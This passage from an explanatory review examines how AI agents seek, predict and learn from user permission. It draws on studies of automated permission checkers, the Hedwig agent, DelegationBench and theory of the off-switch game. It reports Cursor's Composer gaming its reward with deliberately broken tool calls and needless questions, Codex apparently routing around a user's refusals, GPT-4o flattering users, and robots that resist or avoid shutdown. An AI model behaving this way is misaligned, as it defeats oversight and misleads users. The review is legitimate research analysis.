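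After its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If she approves the action it asks about, auto mode resumes. Her decision matters more than in an ordinary prompt because the classifier has already blocked several actions, but it isn't clear that she will be more careful. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the group that answered all 18 prompts.

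Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautioned that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments, but its questions gave users a chance to correct a misunderstanding before the agent acted on it.

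Auto mode replaces the user's approvals and does not learn from them. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so if a user writes "don't push" and the software later removes that message to shorten a long conversation, the limit can be lost. To make the limit permanent, the user has to write a rule in the settings, whereas the agents in the next section try to infer such rules from the user's answers. Auto mode also leaves those agents with less to learn from, because there are far fewer approvals and refusals to record.

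*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar automated check in Cursor, another coding tool. The check can open files before deciding, so it can read a script instead of judging it by name. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and explains each block to the agent. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

### Rules that nobody stated

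An independent test produced much worse results for automated checks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They recorded each action an agent submitted to its checker and compared the checker's decision with a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

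| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 1.17 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.97 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 0.87 |

The ratios, calculated from the published counts, are all close to 1. On these tasks, a checker's approval was about as uninformative as a tired user's, and none of the three checkers distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions to a statistically significant degree.

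The tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting files that belong to a colleague, and the checker approves. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user never said so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The user would have known those rules, but a careful human reviewer who didn't could have made the same mistakes.

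Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and ran the checks again. For Claude Code's checker, the miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% differs from the 54% in the table because the checker doesn't always give the same answer twice. The other two checkers still had miss rates of 20% to 26%. Switching to stronger models without adding the sentence did not consistently help. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

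This helps reconcile the results with Anthropic's 89%. A checker can tell from a command's text that it would be dangerous in almost any project, but deleting a colleague's files is wrong because of something the user knows and the checker doesn't. The sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often won't be.

Real users may not want to commit themselves in advance, either. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67%, the highest share of any group. Choosing "ask" protects users only if they consider their answers, and this group stopped fewer of those actions overall than the people who had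 set no rules.

### Testing whether approvals are real

An agent or its developer can test how carefully a supervisor answers before relying on her approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tracking response times, edits and refusals, occasionally planting a bad proposal, and using the results to classify the agent. If people approve by reflex, the agent would count as one that handles whole tasks by itself and have to meet the requirements for that class, even if its settings require human approval.

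Response time is the easiest of these measures to collect. Someone who approves a ten-line command within half a second can't have read it. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the user may have been reading carefully or away from the screen. An edit is better evidence of attention, since the user has to read at least part of a proposal to change it. But people have little reason to edit a routine command, so a lack of edits doesn't prove carelessness.

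Planted errors are the most direct measure of how often this particular supervisor approves something wrong, which the agent needs to know. Suppose she approves 97% of ordinary requests and five of ten planted errors. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If she approves nine of the ten, the ratio is about 1.08. Both rates come from the same person, so there is no need to combine data from ordinary users and paid testers.

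Ten planted errors are enough for a rough estimate of how well a supervisor catches mistakes. A supervisor who catches half of all errors will catch at least four out of ten 83% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% will catch that many only about 4% of the time. But at one planted error per 100 prompts, the test takes 1,000 prompts, and her attention may change during that time. The errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If they are too obvious, she can learn to spot them while still approving a plausible command that deletes the wrong files.

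## Hedwig and permission prediction: learning one user's limits

Claude Code's auto mode applies one classifier to all its users and doesn't learn from their answers. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in to suit a single developer. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get past review.

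### Fixed rules first, then a score

Hedwig uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write code. A separate program on the developer's computer decides whether each proposed action needs a check-in, and the model never receives that program's scores.

The program checks fixed rules first. The developer can write these in ordinary language, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", and the program enforces them whatever the model proposes. Softer instructions, such as reusing existing code where possible, go only into the model's prompt. Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified each rule before saving it, so she can notice if a prohibition has been misclassified as advice.

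If no fixed rule settles the matter, the program calculates a score by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃)).

The 13 features *x* include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, how risky that type of change is, and how often the developer approved or refused similar actions. Each weight *w* sets how strongly a feature raises or lowers the score, and *b* is a constant. The researchers chose the starting weights, and Hedwig adjusts them after every decision. In the standard method for doing this, each weight changes by

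learning rate × (decision − score) × *x*,

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the score is 0.7 and the feature's value is 2. A refusal then lowers the weight by 0.14, while an approval raises it by only 0.06, because Hedwig already expected an approval.

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Acts, and lists the action in the session summary |
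| 0.20 to 0.90 | Acts, and flags the action for inspection afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

These cut-offs come from the paper's demonstration, in which the developer had asked for fewer interruptions. The lower one is very permissive. If the score is the probability that she would approve, Hedwig goes ahead with actions she would refuse three times out of four. By the usual rule for acting or asking, a threshold of 20% makes sense only if a question is 80% as bad as an error. Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in loses the user about two seconds, so an error would have to be no worse than losing 2.5 seconds.

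Hedwig has other safeguards. It runs the project's tests on approved changes, asks about plans that involve several files, and flags doubtful actions so that the developer can reverse them. But reversing a change takes more than 2.5 seconds, and some changes can't be reversed. Hedwig doesn't yet take that into account.

### Written corrections and revoked trust

Hedwig stores the developer's corrections separately, as short notes, and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt in later tasks. In the demonstration, the model asked how a new function should receive its input, and the developer chose one of two designs. In the next session, Hedwig retrieved her guidance and the model didn't need to ask again. Hedwig's own rules and scores triggered three check-ins in both sessions, so the drop in total check-ins from four to three came entirely from the written note.

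The developer can also revoke trust for one topic. A single command makes Hedwig check in before every future change to the project's API, the interface other programs rely on, no matter how many such changes she has approved. Her record on other topics stays the same. This is much faster than waiting for refusals to lower a score. It also lets her take autonomy back, which the formal rule for competence-aware systems did not provide for.

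### Eleven operations and two simulated developers

To test whether Hedwig adapts, the researchers invented 20 past decisions for each of two developers and trained Hedwig on them three times. The cautious developer had refused every change to an API, data model or configuration and approved everything else. The permissive one had approved 19 of 20 changes. Hedwig then carried out two programming tasks with 11 file operations in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with each developer's preferences written in an instruction file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations required a check-in.

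| Agent | Developer | Check-ins | Required ones caught | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, written rules | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None required | 4 |
| Claude Code, written rules | Permissive | 0 | None required | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes to the inputs that functions accept, although its instructions explicitly told it to. The comparison leaves out its ordinary permission prompts, which would have appeared before every edit regardless of the instructions. A developer could also enforce such a rule in software, but she would have to write it herself.

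Each agent ran only once under each condition. If both were equally likely to catch a required check-in, Hedwig would still do this much better by luck about one time in five. Hedwig caught all four required check-ins, but its true miss rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. No real developer took part, and Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative.

It is also unclear how much learning contributed. Hedwig is designed to keep asking about API changes even when it trusts the developer, and the four required check-ins all concerned new or changed public functions. If its four unneeded check-ins for the permissive developer were about these same operations, Hedwig would have asked about them whatever its training. Learning from the cautious developer would then have added only two unneeded check-ins.

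Hedwig's design could also go wrong with real users because it treats a developer who approves at least 90% of actions as preferring fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so most would probably meet that threshold, including careful users whose agent rarely proposes anything bad. Hedwig does record how closely the developer reviews each change, which might help it discount approvals she gave without reading.

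### A weight that moves the wrong way

Shukla and colleagues also include a table showing how training changed some of the weights. It adds a third simulated developer, who approves tests and documentation but refuses large changes to many files. According to the paper, a positive number means that the feature now pushes more strongly towards automatic approval.

| Feature | Cautious | Permissive | Mixed |
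|---|---|---|---|
| Risky type of change | +0.24 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| Model's confidence | +0.27 | +0.81 | +0.49 |
| Security-related | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Earlier refusals | −0.27 | −0.83 | −0.50 |

The first row is the opposite of what you would expect. The developer who refused every API change made Hedwig more lenient about risky changes, while the one who approved nearly everything made it stricter. The same problem appears in the demonstration, where the paper interprets a shift of +0.13 as Hedwig penalising API changes.

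Reversing all the signs in the table would fix the first row, but it would also make the model's confidence count against an action and earlier refusals count in its favour.

The starting weights might explain part of this result, but the paper doesn't give them, and the table shows only changes from them. If the weight for risky changes started at −1, a shift of +0.24 would leave it at −0.76, and risk would still count against an action. If Hedwig started out stricter than even the cautious developer, her approvals of ordinary changes could have relaxed it, but the permissive developer should then have relaxed it further, and the table shows the opposite.

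With 13 features and so few decisions, the individual weights may also be hard to interpret. For example, API changes tend to come with earlier refusals, so the weight for one can include some of the other's effect. The paper also describes the data inconsistently. It gives both 15 and 20 as the number of decisions behind the table. In one place the permissive developer objects only to security-related changes, and in another she refuses only one very large change.

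Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the program stores this one feature in reverse, with high values for safe changes. That would explain the whole row and the demonstration, but it contradicts the paper's definition. The code is public, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, the table is poor evidence that Hedwig learns a developer's attitude to risk.

### Predicting which data a user will share

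In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 participants in the US train a fictional assistant for purposes such as travel, health and finance. Each participant answered 20 imaginary requests for permission to share data with a tool. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

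In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. When participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat these mistakes.

The researchers combined two ways of predicting an answer. A language model read the participant's earlier answers, along with her age group, education and attitude to privacy. A second method, collaborative filtering, looked for participants with similar answers and predicted that she would answer as they did, as a shopping site does when it recommends products. The researchers gave the language model the most confident of these predictions as extra examples.

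The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time. When the researchers counted only predictions with a confidence of at least 91%, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered 26% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

The table shows the effect of a participant's own history. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a "share" prediction, which is the second column divided by the third.

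| Earlier questions used | Predicts sharing when she would share | Predicts sharing when she would refuse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 30.6% | 2.1 |
| 1–4 | 79.1% | 25.4% | 3.1 |
| 2–8 | 83.6% | 21.2% | 3.9 |
| 3–12 | 84.7% | 18.7% | 4.5 |
| 4–16 | 85.2% | 15.2% | 5.6 |

With no history, overall accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting "share". A history of one to four questions raised it to 77.7%. After about eight questions, more history barely helped the system recognise what the participant would share, but it kept reducing wrongful sharing. Even with the full history, the system would share data in 15% of the cases where she had said "never".

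These figures exclude every answer in which the participant wanted to be asked next time. Those answers were the majority, since "always" and "never" together made up only about 45% on average. So the study shows that a system can often predict people's choices when they are willing to decide in advance, but not whether it can recognise when they want to be asked. Friday's permission tree addressed that question.

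Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. One participant was generally happy to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about finances, shopping or social life. The system predicted only 49% of this person's answers correctly, apparently because it applied what it had learned from one group of topics to the other.

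It had similar trouble with sensitive data. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but 59.1% for payment details. Most errors with payment details were overly cautious, as the system refused 87.5% of the requests participants would have allowed. But with employment details and travel history, it would have shared 28.6% of what they wanted to withhold.

### Limits that people state, and limits they keep

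The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that software practitioners hold some limits absolutely. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never give it their email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Other answers depended on the circumstances. For example, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing if the access had clear boundaries. Respondents were more cautious about file deletion, with 69% less willing to allow it and another 23% who would never allow it.

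An agent should store a user's absolute limits as fixed rules, because enough approvals of other actions can raise any learned score. It has to ask each user for these limits rather than adopt the majority's, since 44% of respondents did not rule out full administrative control.

An agent that learns only "don't run this command" from a refusal may also look for another command that has the effect the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in some other way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

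People don't always keep to their own limits. Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle certain actions. The assistant later asked about 56 actions that went beyond the task and that the same participant had earlier answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of them, and about half of the participants in that group did this at least once. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the context, and others may have approved without thinking. An agent can't easily tell which happened, so it should treat such an approval as covering one action and keep the limit until the user explicitly removes it.

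### Whether models recognise that they need permission

An agent with no record of its user's answers has to judge from the request itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and at least two of them agreed on 149.

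The models matched the students' majority choice 50.6% to 73.4% of the time, while always asking for permission would have scored 47.7%. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that mostly looked for risky words, and it scored 69.1%, better than eight of the ten models. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model understands when it needs permission.

To find out what the models responded to, Pochampally included 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in only one respect. For example, in one scenario an agent tidying a folder might move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it might delete the file permanently.

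| Change to the scenario | Change in how often models acted unasked |
|---|---|
| The user didn't ask for this action | −78 to −100 points |
| The action can't be undone | −17 to −63 points |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 points |
| Other people will see the result | −17 to +2 points |

The second and third rows are less reliable than the first, because 13 of those 24 pairs also differed in some other way. Still, some models barely adjusted to higher stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model, but in none of the 12 pairs about stakes did it change how often it acted.

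Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is uncertain because the models now had to come up with the action themselves and nothing in the task mentioned permission. But a developer who tests an agent by asking whether it would need permission may greatly overestimate how often it will ask.

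The models did much better with explicit rules. Three of them decided correctly 97% to 100% of the time when a written policy settled whether to ask. This fits the earlier finding that automated checkers improved when the request stated which items the agent could change. In Hedwig's test, however, Claude Code missed two of four required check-ins despite having written rules. It was partway through a programming task, whereas the policy tests presented one decision at a time. Software can enforce such rules without relying on the model to remember them.

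A yes can be hard to interpret when the question was unclear. When a task ended with a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval. After simple requests for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. It acted much less often after the same reply to another 107 questions, which also offered an alternative, asked about timing or requested information. If an agent logged all of these replies as approvals, many would be answers to questions that a yes couldn't settle.

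### From common actions to rare ones

Hedwig and the data-sharing system both learn mostly from small, frequent requests, which are poor evidence of how a user would answer a rare, high-stakes one. Suppose Hedwig scores a routine edit at 73% and a change that restructures the customer database at 12%, so it asks before touching the database. The developer then approves routine edits until their score reaches 99%. If only the constant *b* changes to produce that increase, the database change rises to 83%, and Hedwig will make it without asking. In practice the other weights would move too, and a fixed rule might still stop the change. But the developer has never answered a question about the database, so nothing in her record rules out that she would refuse every such change.

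Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If one request in 100 is rare, a system that is right on 99% of routine requests but only half of the rare ones will still be right 98.5% of the time.

Evidence of an agent's competence may carry over between tasks better than evidence of what it is allowed to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for several tasks. They carried a general impression of its competence from one task to the next, but the control they wanted changed sharply when an action was irreversible and visible to other people. So success with drafts may be some evidence that an agent can write a good public post, but not that it may publish one unasked. The models in *DelegationBench*, by contrast, hardly responded to whether other people would see the result.

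As a remedy, *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone only if the probability that it has authority exceeds a threshold that rises with the action's severity. If a question takes two seconds, the cost rule puts this threshold at 96.7% for a mistake that wastes a minute, 99.94% for one that wastes an hour, and 99.9986% for one that wastes a 40-hour week. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely from 20 decisions about other things, so the agent would have to ask every time.

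Jarmak recommends an explicit rule that irreversible actions and those with wide effects always need human approval, however many routine successes the agent has had. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing that applies a similar policy by default. The agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Users can remove these protections by choosing the system's "autopilot" setting.

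An agent can always ask before rare actions without interrupting its user much. If it takes 200 actions a working day and one in 1,000 is irreversible, asking before each irreversible action means one question a week. The user may also read that question more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

For actions that are neither routine nor irreversible, Yan suggests that the agent propose a narrow rule after repeated approvals and apply it only if the user confirms it. For example, after the user has approved several messages to one colleague, the agent could offer to write to that colleague without asking first, while still checking before it writes to anyone new. Yan also suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Friday's five-minute limit was similar, but it wasn't restricted to reversible actions.

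## When users' reactions become the training reward

When a developer refuses an edit, Hedwig treats the refusal as evidence of what she wants. A company that trains its own model can instead turn such reactions into a reward, a score it trains the model to increase.

Suppose a coding agent gets +1 when the user keeps an edit, −1 when she rejects it and 0 when the agent makes no edit. An edit she would keep 40% of the time scores −0.2 on average, so training will favour anything that scores 0, such as asking a question or giving up. Some questions will be worthwhile, but the agent will ask even when the answer is obvious, because the score leaves out the user's time. The agent also gets +1 when she keeps a faulty edit because she overlooked the fault.

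An agent that treats a user's reactions as evidence of what she wants gains nothing by preventing her from rejecting an edit. The edit would be just as bad, and the agent would know less about her preferences. The competence-aware planner learns from overrides but also counts each one as a penalty, so its simulated car avoided places where it needed help.

### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

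Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the people who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from users' interactions with the current version. It converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for significant regressions, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can update Composer several times a day. Frequent updates keep the data relevant, because reactions to an older version may concern behaviour that the current one no longer shows.

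Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for the reward, but part of it depends on the model's edits. They tested the training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The first two figures are hard to interpret without baselines or margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is also partly a form of silence, since the user may have checked it or never looked at it.

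Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to make invalid tool calls (the commands a model uses to read files or run programs) on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call.

Discarding examples with broken tool calls can raise a model's measured success rate even as it completes fewer tasks. Suppose a model gets 95% of 80 easy tasks right and 30% of 20 hard ones, so it completes 82 of the 100. If it then breaks its tool call on every hard task and the developers discard those examples, its measured success rate rises from 82% to 95%, although it completes only 76 tasks. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

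The second trick was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalise Composer for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward to keep editing rates stable.

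They don't explain the extra questions. With scores of +1, −1 and 0, an agent would go back to editing whenever the user was more likely than not to keep the result. If rejected edits lost points and kept ones earned none, even an edit with a 99% chance of being kept would score worse on average than a question. Whatever the cause, the extra questions were poor evidence that users wanted more check-ins. In *CharacterFlywheel*, by contrast, the predicted ratings undervalued clarifying questions.

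Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each trick a model uses to earn reward shows developers a flaw they can fix. Developers can learn from the tricks this way only if they also measure something other than the reward, as Composer's developers did when they tracked how often it made edits.

Users can also prefer a model that holds back. Cursor had already used live feedback to train Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers otherwise worked as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. A programmer loses little when Tab doesn't make a suggestion, because she is typing anyway, but when Composer holds back, work she asked for may not get done.

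### Thumbs-up for flattery

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes made at the same time together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. OpenAI didn't measure how much the ratings contributed.

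Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 12% of answers that agree with them and 8% of those that don't, whether or not the answer is correct. A system that knew this and treated the ratings as evidence would conclude nothing from them about correctness. But a model trained to raise its ratings would get 50% more thumbs-up by always agreeing with users than by never agreeing.

The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's A/B tests normally count thumbs-up ratings too, so they were likely to favour a model that had learned to get them. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

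In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would still be a score, but flattery would raise it less if users eventually noticed they had received bad advice. An agent trained on approvals could go wrong in a similar way, by learning to propose whatever its supervisor approves most readily.

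### Reading users' follow-up messages

Most users never press a rating button, but their next message often shows whether the last response was good. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such messages. Paid workers played a game with the model in which both saw the same ten abstract shapes. The worker described three to five of them over up to 20 turns, and the model had to select exactly those.

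After each round of games, the researchers used a copy of the original model to judge from the worker's later messages whether the worker approved of each selection. "Good" or a move to the next shape counted as positive, while "try again" counted as negative. In the most successful version, they trained the playing model only on selections labeled positive.

Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought the original model back for the last round, it won only 33%, so the gain didn't come from the workers getting better at the game. More than 90% of the selections labelled positive had drawn a satisfied or neutral reaction from the worker. Versions that also used the negative labels did worse. A negative label shows that one selection was wrong but not which of the many others was right.

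In the game, the model had little chance to earn undeserved approval. It could only select or deselect shapes, so it couldn't flatter the worker or ask a needless question, and the worker could immediately see whether a selection was right. Users of a coding agent often can't immediately tell whether its work is right, so they may thank it for work it hasn't done, as the customers in Kongsilp's test did. Chen and colleagues also warn that malicious users could praise harmful answers on purpose.

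### Why an uncertain agent gains from a veto

Composer gained by avoiding its users' judgement, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which an agent gains by seeking a person's judgement. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot tries to do what is best for her, but only she knows for certain what the action is worth to her.

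Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and dropping the action yields 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so asking her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

In general, a perfect judge improves on the robot's best other option by the smaller of two amounts:

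*P*(good) × average gain if good, and *P*(bad) × average loss if bad.

Here the two values are 6 and 8, so the improvement is 6. The improvement is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

This depends on treating the veto as evidence. If the person's choice were as unrelated to the action's value as a lightning strike that cuts the power, letting her decide could never be better than the better of the other two options. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by asking a perfect judge, and it does worse by asking anyone who might judge wrongly.

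Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to people who make mistakes of any kind. The value of asking is

*P*(good) × *P*(she allows it if good) × average gain − *P*(bad) × *P*(she allows it if bad) × average loss.

(The last term of the printed theorem uses the chance that she stops a bad action, but the proof has the correct version.) With the approval rates from Claude Code's users and testers, 97% for good actions and 86.4% for bad ones, asking yields 5.82 − 6.91, or about −1.1, which is better than acting unasked but worse than dropping the action. The table also includes the participants in Yan's experiment.

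| Who decides | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of asking | Asking is best if the chance that the action is good is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | Anything between 0 and 100% |
| Yan's participants | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.4 | 46–95% |
| Claude Code users and testers | 97% | 86.4% | −1.1 | 64–90% |

The robot should drop the action below the range in the last column and act without asking above it. The range narrows as the person becomes less reliable.

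The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks, that there is only one decision, and that the robot learns only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Designers can't avoid this simply by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful.

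### Faulty beliefs and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents the main objection to the off-switch game, which is that the robot's beliefs may be wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the game. In Carey's example, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function 10% of the time. Independently, a certain action is worth −50 to the person in half of all cases, but the faulty robot values it at +54. If she orders a shutdown, the robot uses the faulty function to decide whether to obey, and carries on. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5. The best possible result is 2, so the person loses on average whatever she orders.

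If the programmers make the robot always obey a shutdown order, the person who can give that order can get an average of +0.9. But the robot may still find a way to avoid situations where she can give it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid. Hedwig's fixed rules are similar in that they apply even when its learned score is wrong.

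Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an agent with correct beliefs may also have reason not to ask, even if the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files that works on only one of two operating systems. The agent knows which system the code works on, but only the user knows which system she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

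| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only if she has version 2.0, which yields an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the agent runs legacy code unasked and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. But if the agent could tell her which code it has, she could always decide correctly, for an average of 2. An informative permission prompt gives a higher average here than skipping the question. However, Garber and colleagues prove that a little more communication can sometimes make it optimal for the agent to ask less often.

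### When to obey a fallible supervisor

In the off-switch game, the robot accepts the person's answer once it has asked. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and may disobey it. The robot infers what she wants from all her past orders. They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if she never makes mistakes.

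Suppose a person repeatedly orders a robot to choose one of the same two options, and 80% of the time she names the one she really prefers. A robot that follows each order is right 80% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, a robot that follows the majority of her last five orders is right 94% of the time, but it sometimes has to disobey her latest order.

The proof assumes that her preferences stay the same and that the robot's model can represent them. The reward also depends only on what the robot does, so overruling her does not in itself lower it. That is a serious omission when her order refuses permission. A user who forbids her assistant to email her director may object to any such email, however good it is.

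Errors in a robot's model of what matters to a person can make its disobedience harmful. In simulations with ten features that mattered to the person, robots that lacked some of them obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than an always-obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. However, a learner with many features risks splitting its data on a coincidence, as discussed earlier for the robots that searched for missing features.

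They also propose a test of whether the robot's model has the right features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their experiment, and checks after each one whether a model fitted to that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. A model with the right features nearly always should, so if the actions often differ, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't hurt the others.

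Carey replies that some errors would pass this test. Suppose an assistant's software records archiving and deleting as the same action, "clear". Its user always tells it to archive her messages, and the assistant correctly predicts "clear" every time. After the trial period, it may start deleting them.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Agents can also learn from overrides by accident, because an override changes how much reward they collect. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator considers the outdoor work more important.

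Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it values the situation *s*′ that its action leads to. Two standard algorithms estimate the value of an action as follows, where *r* is the immediate reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count:

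Q-learning: *r* + γ × (value of the best action available in *s*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (value of the action actually taken in *s*′).

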